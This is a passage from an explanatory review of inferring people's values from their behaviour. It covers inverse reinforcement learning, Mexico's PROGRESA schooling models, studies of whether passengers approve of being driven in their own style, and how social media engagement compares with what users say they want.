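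This approach replaces an assumption with evidence. If the aim is to design the next subsidy, it seems wasteful to ignore how thousands of families responded to the last one. But the same responses can then no longer serve as an independent test. A model with a free κ could match PROGRESA's average effect even if its explanation of that effect were wrong.

In their 2023 review, Todd and Wolpin suggest that researchers hold back one group to test the model, then refit it to everybody before using it to design new programmes. The test has to come first because researchers can't use the held-out group for a fresh test once they have seen it.

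The two teams also made different assumptions about the control families. If these families expected to join the programme later, they might have kept their children in school in anticipation, and the experiment would understate the programme's effect. Attanasio and colleagues allowed for this, but the evidence was mixed according to Todd and Wolpin, who assumed no anticipation. They point out that anticipation should have affected behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, and their model fits both years about equally well.

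### Readers who pay or wait

Researchers can test methods from machine learning in the same way. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) applies an extended version of Fu and colleagues' 2017 method to 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in instalments. At the end of each episode, readers decide whether to stop or continue, and continuing may cost money or require a wait. Two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

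The researchers needed to separate readers' enjoyment of the next episode from their hopes for later ones. Their anchor was the option to stop reading, which has a reward of zero and leads to nothing further. With a noise scale of 1, the probability of stopping then reveals how much the reader expects from the rest of the story:

V(s) = −log π(stop | s)

The reward for reading the next episode follows by subtraction:

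R(s, read) = log π(read | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose 20% of readers stop at one point in a story and 10% stop after the next episode. The values at these two points are 1.61 and 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading the episode is −0.22 + 1.61 − 2.07 = −0.69. The negative reward means readers are putting up with the episode, or its price, for what comes later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same behaviour gives a reward of +0.24. Stopping provides a reference point for the reward, but researchers still have to know how much readers care about the future.

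Lee and colleagues used the fitted model to forecast the effect of new pricing rules. They conclude that making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones would increase revenue while preserving overall readership. Rawat and Rust write that the model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour in a field experiment, but they give no figures. The abstract by Lee and colleagues mentions simulated changes but no field experiment. Their study is therefore much weaker evidence than the Mexican study, where anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome for each group.

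*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, a separate study with Vineet Kumar, describes data that a detailed test could use. A US fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series with over a million users. Moderate cuts could increase revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, though in some series they increased it among loyal readers. A model fitted to reading behaviour from before the change would have to predict where revenue rose and where it fell. The platform did not assign the cuts at random, so researchers would have to allow for differences between the series.

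### Forecasts that survive an unsettled reward

A successful forecast doesn't mean that researchers have found the one correct reward. As with the toll on the quiet street, some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the original behaviour. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), whose work Rawat and Rust cite, studied which ones. Payments are the easiest case. Let R be one reward, and let R′ be an equivalent one produced by potential shaping. Adding the same payment b to both gives

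R′ + b = (R + b) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The right-hand side is a shaped version of R + b, so R + b and R′ + b imply the same behaviour as long as the payment doesn't change what each action leads to. Researchers therefore don't have to know which reward is right, but they need to know how much the payment is worth in units of reward. In Mexico, the children's wages provided this information.

PROGRESA comes close to this case. Attending school led to the same grades as before, and the fitted reward was nearly linear in consumption. The experiment could therefore test whether Todd and Wolpin had the right exchange rate between pesos and schooling, and whether their choice model was adequate. But it couldn't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because they all predict the same response.

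Predictions are riskier when a policy changes what an action leads to. About 15% of school years in the data ended with the child failing to complete the grade. Suppose a tutoring scheme cut this to 5%, and two equivalent rewards differed by a potential that was 5,000 pesos higher after passing than after failing. If the rewards are defined by situation and action, each has the old failure rate built into it. Ignoring discounting, the value of attending would then differ between the two rewards by 0.10 × 5,000, or 500 pesos a year. The two rewards could therefore produce different attendance forecasts under the scheme, even though they produced identical forecasts for the subsidy.

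### How different must two environments be?

Behaviour in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, the demonstrators' discount factors, or both. The proof assumes that the demonstrators share one reward and follow the softmax rule with a known noise scale. The result by Rolland and colleagues on demonstrators in different environments builds on this proof.

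In each environment, any set of values V for the situations yields a reward that fits the behaviour. With a noise scale of 1, the same reward must satisfy

R(s, a) = log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

R(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next situations s′. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives one equation for each situation and action. With 10 situations and three actions, there are 30 equations for 20 unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in this setting, so at most 19 of the equations can be independent. If 19 are, the reward is settled up to that constant. If the environments are too similar, fewer are independent and some ambiguity remains.

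Cao and colleagues' condition was hard to check in practice. Rolland and colleagues turned it into this count of independent equations, which a computer can do from the transition probabilities alone. They also give a weaker condition under which any reward that fits two environments will produce the best behaviour in a third. A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour in a particular new environment may therefore not need to determine the whole reward.

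By this count, PROGRESA's payments don't provide a second environment. If the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, adding any set of numbers to both V₁ and V₂ leaves the equations satisfied. A new road, or a change in how often children fail a grade, could reveal more about these values than a larger subsidy.

The count also assumes perfect knowledge of behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that this is not enough when data are finite, because the error in the reward depends on how much the environments differ. Suppose one environment reveals u + v and another reveals u + 1.1v, where u and v are two unknown parts of the reward. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.1v, so if each measurement may be wrong by up to 0.05, the estimate of v may be wrong by up to 1. If the second environment reveals u − v instead, the estimate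 of v is wrong by at most 0.05. Both pairs pass the test for unlimited data, but the first is of little practical use.

This makes the choice of environment important. The algorithm by Villin and colleagues for choosing environments begins by observing behaviour in every available one in turn, because it needs a reasonable estimate of the reward before it can tell which environment would be most informative. Their central result limits how much true reward someone would lose in environment P by acting on the estimate:

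loss in P ≤ (information still to be gained from P) × (current uncertainty)

The loss can be large only where behaviour depends on the reward in a way that earlier observations have not revealed. The maximum loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In a completely new environment, some error may remain however much more data is collected, because behaviour there may depend on something that none of the other environments could reveal.

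These guarantees assume a linear reward with known features. The method suits settings such as driving simulators, where road conditions are easy to change but human drivers' time is scarce. A government can't change conditions in villages as easily, but it can use the same reasoning to plan an experiment. Varying what families receive, and on what conditions, gives evidence about more parts of the model, though paying every village in the same way gives a more precise estimate of one effect.

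### One kind of change

After comparing their forecasts with the experiment, Todd and Wolpin used the model to evaluate programmes that Mexico had not tried. They simulated families from marriage until the mother was 59. Without any programme, the simulated girls completed an average of 6.29 years of school by age 16 and the boys 6.42.

| Programme | Extra years, girls | Extra years, boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
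|---|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 26,096 |
| Half the subsidy | 0.27 | 0.26 | 12,318 |
| Double the subsidy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 59,956 |
| Payments 43% higher, but only in grades 6–9 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 25,193 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade | 0.21 | 0.16 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 237,000 |
| A junior secondary school in every village | 0.10 | 0.13 | not given |

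The fourth row is the most useful for a government, since the predicted gain in schooling is about a quarter larger for slightly less money. The experiment supports these forecasts to different degrees. Halving the subsidy is close to what it tested, while doubling it requires some extrapolation. The forecast for moving the money to higher grades depends on how parents use one child's payment to keep another in school.

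The remaining rows depend on parts of the model that the experiment barely tested, so a model could predict the response to PROGRESA correctly and still be wrong about all of them. The bonus of 30,000 pesos is about two and a half times the parents' average annual income, and its effect depends on how far ahead parents plan. The effect of the unconditional payment depends on what families do with extra income that doesn't require sending a child to school. The forecast for new schools depends on how much parents dislike a long journey to school, which Todd and Wolpin inferred from differences between villages.

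The lifetime simulations are also less accurate than the one-year forecasts. Without the subsidy, they underpredict attendance at ages 12 to 15 by 6 to 10 percentage points. They predict that about 20% of girls and 23% of boys will finish ninth grade, but about 31% of both already did. This is a serious problem for a forecast about a bonus for finishing ninth grade, because the government would have to pay it for many more children than the model predicts.

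A larger-scale policy change may alter things that the model holds fixed. If many children leave work for school, employers may offer higher wages to those who remain. Todd and Wolpin simulated the original subsidy with a 25% rise in children's wages, and the gain in schooling fell to 85% of the original forecast for girls and 69% for boys. They chose 25% as an illustration because they had no estimate of how employers would respond.

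Even an accurate forecast for every programme in the table wouldn't show what parents value, for much the same reason as with the traveller who avoids a toll road. In the model's largest group of families, about 85% of girls aged 12 to 15 attend school, compared with 37% in the next largest. The model attributes much of this gap to parents in the second group valuing schooling less. But these parents might instead think the local school is bad, underestimate what an education is worth, or need money they can't borrow. Parents with any of these reasons might send a daughter to school in return for a subsidy.

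## Being driven in one's own style: do people approve?

An accurate forecast doesn't show what people value, so researchers can also ask them. Endorsement is the demonstrator's approval of the inferred reward, or of behaviour produced from it. It comes from the person whose values are in question rather than from outside experts. Driving suits this test because someone who has driven a car can later ride in a self-driving one and say whether they like how it drives.

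Many researchers have assumed that people would approve of being driven in their own style. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used IRL to tune a self-driving planner and judged it by how closely it matched human driving. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) describes its inferred rewards as representing users' preferences, but its evidence is that driving styles could be imitated and predicted. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that users would expect a self-driving car to drive much as they do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies that personalise driver assistance generally measure how well the system copies manual driving and never ask drivers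 for their opinion.

### Fifteen students and a disguised replay

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 15 students approved of being driven in their own style. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. In a later session, the student rode as a passenger through six of these tasks, which the researchers combined into four. Each ride came in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Students rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. They did not know that one of the styles was their own.

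In pilot runs, people had recognised their own driving from mistakes that the simulator caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, Basu and colleagues adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, and showed the tasks in a different order. They also smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway but kept the distances between cars, so the students judged a slightly tidied version of their own driving.

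To compare styles, the researchers gave each one a defensiveness score for each task:

defensiveness = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k)/k

Each z measures one driving feature, such as the gap to the car ahead, in standard deviations from the average student. The sign is reversed for speeds, so a higher score always means more caution. In the right-turn task, a student who approached the junction one standard deviation slower than average but took the turn half a standard deviation faster than average would score (1 − 0.5)/2, or 0.25.

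On average, students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The test treated about 60 ratings from only 15 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, but even someone who chose their own style 80% of the time would have a 59% chance of doing so.

Careless ratings probably don't explain the shift towards caution. The average student scores about zero by construction, while the aggressive and defensive cars together averaged about −0.3 across the four tasks. Random choices would therefore have made the preferred style look more aggressive.

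The shift was significant in only two of the four tasks, one with a lane change in fast traffic and one with a left turn at lights. In the task with the slowing car, the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. The "defensive" car scored −0.22 there, making it less cautious than the average student, yet several students who drove more cautiously than it did still preferred it. One of them complained that the replay of their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

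That student was not unusual. Across tasks, the defensiveness of the style students preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs. The style they believed was theirs, however, correlated at only 0.40 with their real style in defensiveness. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of students failed to pick out their own driving. Guessing among the four styles would fail 75% of the time, so the students did have some idea of how they drove.

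Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But students rated preference and similarity to their own driving in the same interview, so the correlation of 0.86 between the two could also have arisen because students who enjoyed a ride assumed it was in their own style.

The study has other weaknesses. Twelve of the students were aged 18 to 24, and they sat at a table in front of a projection screen that gave no sensation of motion. Students rated only four styles, so the ratings show which of those they liked best, but not what they would have chosen freely. A single score for defensiveness leaves out anything else they noticed about the driving.

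### Replays, imitations and a set of controls

Later studies used better simulators and reached mixed results. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation* (Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and Romano, 2022), 24 people at Leeds gave feedback while they rode in a replay of their own drive and with three other controllers. The replay received the most positive feedback, but its lead was statistically significant only over the fast controller, especially on sharp curves, so people may have liked a slower car about as much as their own driving.

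Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, found a clearer preference for caution. They secretly recorded how 32 people steered along a winding rural road in a moving-platform simulator, then had the simulator drive them along the same road in four styles. These included a passive style that cut corners only slightly and moved away from oncoming lorries, a lane-centred style that aimed for the middle of the lane, and a sporty style that cut corners and allowed stronger acceleration.

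| Ride | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Lane-centred | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style beat the replay significantly on all three measures. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and another 59% saw some resemblance. But software had controlled the speed even during the manual drives, so participants were judging only their own steering. Half of them had never used a driving simulator, and an exact replay would have reproduced any clumsy corrections they made, whereas a computer steered smoothly in the other three styles. The Leeds replay may have done better partly because people there were judging a fuller version of their own driving.

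In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove manually on a simulated motorway, then used a screen to adjust how an automated car followed, overtook and changed lanes. This gave them more choice than a limited menu of styles. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the manual ones, kept longer gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Some of these differences may have come from the car rather than people's choices, since the settings did not include lane position. The manual drive also always came first, so the order may have affected the results.

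Shah and colleagues also report that people's automated style was often inversely related to their manual style. This could be an artefact of the calculation. If they standardised the manual and automated drives together, a general move towards caution would produce negative similarity scores even if the fastest manual driver still chose the fastest car.

An average can also hide disagreement. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate each driver's style and to produce more cautious and more aggressive versions of it. Of the 24 people who rode in all of these, more than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the imitation, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution. People who reported driving fast rated the aggressive version relatively well, whereas some earlier studies found that aggressive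 drivers want a calmer car.

These studies suggest that the typical passenger does not want to be driven more aggressively than they drive themselves. Their findings differ on whether a passenger's own style is a good choice, which seems to depend on the person, the task and the alternatives offered.

### Approval of cars and robots that optimise an inferred reward

These five studies replayed driving, imitated it or compared it with chosen settings. None inferred a reward and then optimised it, though doing so can give a better ride than a replay. If a driver wobbles evenly around the middle of the lane, a replay wobbles too, but IRL can treat the wobble as noise and infer that the middle is best. A car that optimised this reward would drive straight, and a driver who rejected the replay might approve of it.

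Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, did optimise an inferred reward, though with only five drivers. They inferred a reward for speed and following distance from each person's manual driving in a simulator. The cruise control then aimed for the following distance with the highest reward at each speed. The researchers measured how often drivers pressed a pedal to override the system, and took this as a sign of disapproval.

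| How the system set the gap | Time spent overriding | Overrides per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Preset chosen by the driver | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Inferred reward | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Preset, then adjusted after overrides | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Inferred reward, then adjusted after overrides | 7.5% | 4.1 |

The reward inferred from manual driving did better than the presets on average, but the presets were crude, offering only gaps of 1, 3 or 4 seconds. The benefit also varied between people. With the inferred reward instead of a preset, one driver's overriding fell from 26.0% of the time to 3.6% in a traffic pattern used for the manual drives, while another's rose from 14.1% to 17.6%. Adjusting the gap after each override helped more than inferring a reward. With this adjustment, starting from the inferred reward hardly changed the time drivers spent overriding, although they intervened less often.

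*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 15 people were asked to teach a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. One version of the robot optimised a reward inferred from five of the person's own demonstrations. The other optimised a reward inferred from one demonstration and 15 questions in which the person ranked possible movements. People judged the second version significantly better at the task, and in many cases the first did not try to reach the goal.

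Palan and colleagues traced this to the inferred reward. Participants had struggled to control the arm with a keyboard, and the algorithm often gave too much weight to avoiding collisions. In one test layout, the block was closer to the robot than in training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. The participants' disapproval therefore reflected a bad inference and wasn't evidence that they wanted something different from what they had tried to demonstrate. The researchers had also told them the goal, so their ratings mostly measured success at an assigned task.

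### Why people might reject their own driving

Suppose a driver usually follows 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead, but sets a self-driving car to follow at 1.8 seconds. If g is the gap, IRL applied to the manual driving might return the reward

R = −(g − 1.2)²

The driver's choice of 1.8 seconds seems to contradict this reward, but there are several possible explanations, and they have different implications.

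One is that passengers want different things from drivers. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. If this is the reason, the inferred reward is right for driving but lacks a term for who is in control:

R = −(g − 1.2 − 0.6m)²

m is 0 when the person drives and 1 when the car does. Because m never changes in manual driving, no amount of manual driving data can reveal the 0.6. Todd and Wolpin had the same difficulty in Mexico, where they could not infer how much families valued a subsidy from families who had never received one.

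Another possibility is that people don't drive the way they want to. This person may always want a gap of 1.8 seconds but creep forward out of habit or impatience. The usual choice model allows for random errors around the best gap but not for consistent errors in one direction, so the inferred reward would wrongly favor a shorter gap. The correct reward would then be −(g − 1.8)², whoever is driving.

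People may also misjudge their own driving. Perhaps the driver is happiest with a gap of 1.2 seconds but asks the car for 1.8, believing that is the gap they keep themselves. In that case, the inferred reward is correct and the driver's stated choice is misleading.

These explanations make different predictions about experiments that the replay studies did not run:

| Experiment | Passengers want different things | Driving falls short | People misjudge themselves |
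|---|---|---|---|
| Show drivers their gap as they drive | Manual gap stays near 1.2 s | Manual gap moves towards 1.8 s | Manual gap stays near 1.2 s |
| Tell some riders that a 1.8 s ride copies their own driving, and others that it copies a stranger's | Similar ratings | Similar ratings | Higher ratings for "your own driving" |
| Let people adjust the car's gap freely for several weeks | Setting stays near 1.8 s | Setting stays near 1.8 s | Setting falls towards 1.2 s |

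The results would need careful interpretation. Displaying the gap might make drivers more cautious simply because they feel watched. Passengers might also shorten the gap over several weeks because they have come to trust the car, a change Haselberger and colleagues expect as self-driving cars become common. More than one explanation could apply to the same person.

The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The students were poor at recognising their own driving, which suggests that they misjudge how they drive. People who set the car themselves shifted towards caution, but that fits any of the explanations. In one task, the students preferred a less cautious style than their own, which counts against the idea that passengers always want more caution.

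A company building a self-driving car may not need to know why people prefer a longer gap as passengers than they keep as drivers. The car should leave 1.8 seconds whether they want the longer gap only when riding or also value it when driving but fail to keep it. The company can also learn from people while the car is driving, as Zhao and colleagues did with overrides. The reason does matter when the inferred reward is used to coach drivers, because a coach should correct a bad habit but not a sensible difference between driving and riding.

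### What approval depends on

People's approval tests more directly than prediction whether a reward describes what they value, but it is also easy to influence. Schwager and colleagues tested a speed control system that learned from drivers' corrections by moving its planned speed, after each drive, towards what the driver had done. Of 43 people, 40 preferred the adaptive system's speeds, but only 34 rated it higher overall than the standard system. Several who liked its speeds but preferred the standard system overall said this was mainly because the adaptive system didn't explain what it was doing. A dashboard message might have been enough to gain their approval, with no change in the driving.

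Expectations may also have influenced the ratings. Participants knew that the systems adapted to them in some way, and all of them tried the adaptive one second, after more practice. The share of time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%, but part of that drop came from how the systems handled speed settings. The standard system reset them after every drive, so drivers had to enter them again, while the adaptive system saved them and the researchers counted only new changes.

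Approval also varies with driving conditions. In the study by Haselberger and colleagues, comfort ratings for the sporty style fell from 6.25 in clear weather to 5.34 in rain. Someone's approval of a car after a few dry miles therefore doesn't show that they would approve of how it behaves in a storm. It also can't identify which reward the car is using, because observationally equivalent rewards would produce the same ride on the same roads.

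A harder problem is that people may approve of whatever flatters them. Haselberger and colleagues note that people may describe their own driving in socially desirable ways. A driver who wants to seem careful may endorse a careful reward and reject an accurate one that reflects their tailgating. Basu and colleagues find it encouraging that people will probably see a car they like as driving in their own style. That would help sell the car, but it means that a passenger saying "that's how I drive" is poor evidence for an inferred reward, because they might say the same about any pleasant ride.

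Researchers can avoid such biases by simulating the passengers, as *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does. One of its three synthetic passengers, Bob, scores each moment of a ride as

speed − 2 × (forward acceleration) − 3 × (sideways acceleration) − 4 × (motion sickness)

with both accelerations counted as positive. This is a form of recovery test. It can show whether a controller adapts to a known preference, but Bob cannot be vain, change his mind or want something that his formula omits.

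Decoys are a partial remedy with real passengers, as they would be with clinicians. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a study that inferred rewards from people's choices between simulated drives. The study asked them to rate the statement "I would like to ride this car" for drives that optimised the inferred reward. It also compared that reward with decoys, which were deliberately altered versions of it.

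However, rewards with altered weights may be too easy to beat. Participants in that study had similar preferences, and nearly all favoured speed and distance from other cars, so they could have approved of a reward because it suits almost anybody. To test whether a reward captures what one person values, the decoys should include rewards inferred from other people.

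## Social media feeds: behaviour compared with what users say they want

Social media users can say whether they like their feeds, but platforms rely mostly on what users do. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a post for two minutes. This method rests on the same assumption as IRL, that people's actions reveal what they want, though it doesn't use IRL itself. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking users about the posts they see and by letting them restrict their own future use.

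### Is there any reward that fits YouTube comments?

Most IRL studies assume that a reward exists and try to infer it. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) first tested whether any reward could explain how people comment on videos. They used data from 2007 to 2015 on about 140,000 videos and over 9 million users. Their main analysis treated the viewers of each of YouTube's 18 categories, such as gaming or news, as a single decision-maker. The situation was whether a video had more than 10,000 views one day after publication. The action, measured a day later, combined the number of comments (fewer than 100, or at least 100) with the balance of likes and dislikes (positive, neutral or negative), giving six possible actions.

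The model assumes that viewers have only a rough idea of how popular a video is, and that paying closer attention costs them effort. Behaviour passes the test if some reward u satisfies two conditions. The first is that viewers could not do better by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs:

Σ_x p(x | a) [u(x, a) − u(x, b)] ≥ 0

Here p(x | a) is the share of videos receiving action a that were in situation x. Suppose music viewers left many comments on 100 videos, 80 of them popular. Then the average reward for leaving many comments, with a weight of 0.8 on popular videos and 0.2 on the rest, must be at least as high as the average reward for leaving few, with the same weights.

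The second condition is about attention. For any two categories i and j,

G_ii + G_jj ≥ G_ij + G_ji

where G_ij is the average reward in category j for someone who pays attention the way viewers of category i do. If swapping the two ways of paying attention would raise the total, at least one group has chosen badly. Each way of paying attention appears once on each side, so its cost cancels out and the researcher doesn't need to know it.

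Of the 153 pairs of categories, 45 passed. These are all the pairs among ten of the categories, so Hoiles and colleagues report that 56% of categories pass. But passing is weak evidence that viewers were pursuing a reward, because the reward has a separate number for each of 12 combinations of situation and action, while only ten independent frequencies describe how viewers of a category behave. A reward that is the same for everything would satisfy the conditions as printed, because both sides would then be equal. The software must have excluded that reward somehow, since 108 pairs failed. When the researchers dropped the attention condition, all 18 categories passed.

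Hoiles and colleagues also report predicting comments with 83% accuracy. They fitted rewards to 80% of the data, then predicted the most common action in the remaining 20% for popular and unpopular videos in each of nine categories. Fifteen of these 18 predictions were right about whether there would be many comments or few, but always predicting many for popular videos and few for unpopular ones would have been right 16 times. Only five predictions matched the exact action. The researchers also report that 15 were within two steps of the right action on their numbered list of six, but always guessing action 4 would have put 17 within two steps.

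The researchers conclude that people prefer to comment on popular videos. But in their data, the number of comments c grows with the number of views v roughly as c = 0.023v^0.88. That gives about 10 comments for 1,000 views and 578 for 100,000, so comments per view fall from 1% to 0.58%. Popular videos may get more comments just because more people see them.

### Users rate the tweets in their feeds

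A better model of comments still wouldn't show whether people were glad they had seen the videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users that kind of question in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which make up the chronological feed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

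The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Users' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader thinks better of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
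| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as evidence of what people want. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed. Neither difference is large. Answers scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 1, so the effect on political tweets equals at most 18 answers in 100 moving from yes to indifferent.

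Internal experiments at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. For political content, users' behaviour therefore conflicts with what they say they want. The audit can't show why, because it compared whole feeds rather than each person's clicks and answers. Users may have clicked on things they didn't want, or the algorithm may have given too much weight to the wrong clicks.

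The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed, and they left readers happier. (By construction, it also scored best on the ratings used to build it, so finding out whether people would prefer such a feed would require new tweets.)

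Ranking by stated preference made the feed less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It made the feed less hostile by showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It also didn't improve how readers felt about either side compared with the engagement-based feed. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents that people could have approved of, since there were only twenty tweets to choose from and half of them were selected for engagement.

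### One stream of clicks from two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform could fail its users even if it only wanted to make them happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

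Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose the user is watching short videos. After each one, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. It therefore wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each of which has a value of v. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self may keep watching. It carries on after each video with probability p, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted videos. If the time spent on each video would otherwise have been worth 1, the averages for a visit are

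number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a positive value. The table shows five feeds in which each wanted video is worth 4.

| Lasting interest (q) | Temptation (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total watched | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
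| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 0, as the user stays away | −3 if the user visited |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

Across the first three rows, the platform makes its videos more tempting and viewing triples, while the value to the user falls by two-thirds. When the videos become slightly more tempting still, the user quits the platform altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". In this version of their model, the most engaging feed that the user will still open always gives the user no net value.

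The third and last rows have the same average number of videos, but one visit is worth 2 and the other 14. More data on the length of visits wouldn't help to tell them apart. Since 1/(1 − q) equals 1 + q/(1 − q), the first formula is the same as

number of videos = 1 + q/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Swapping q and p leaves both this and the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. If the platform records only how long people stay, the two feeds are observationally equivalent, like Rewards A and B in the two-street example.

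In the model, temptation can sometimes make a visit more valuable. If the value of a wanted video rises with temptation, say to 4 + 2p, and q stays at 0.5, then a visit is worth 6 when p is 0 and 7 when p is 0.5, but its value falls as p rises further. A platform therefore has to know what kind of content it has. Whether people come back could be some evidence, because in the model the reflective self makes that choice. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation method that uses return visits in this way.

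Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Clicks can't confirm this, and someone who thinks spontaneous enjoyment counts just as much would calculate the value of a visit differently.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much phone use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to the limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached.

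The limits were optional, but 78% of people set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks of the experiment. Having the option reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Without the limits, those minutes would have appeared in a phone's usage log like any others, and a reward fitted to that log would have counted them as time the person wanted to spend on the apps.

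The researchers also offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Use today therefore seems to increase use later, so an estimate of unwanted use should include the later use that results from poor self-control today. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues calculate that removing self-control problems would eventually cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

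The 22 minutes is a measured effect, while the 31% also depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. The calculation assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, an assumption the researchers regard as conservative. But their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect the tool would have had less effect without this help. The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic. When the researchers adjusted the sample to look more like the US population, the estimate rose.

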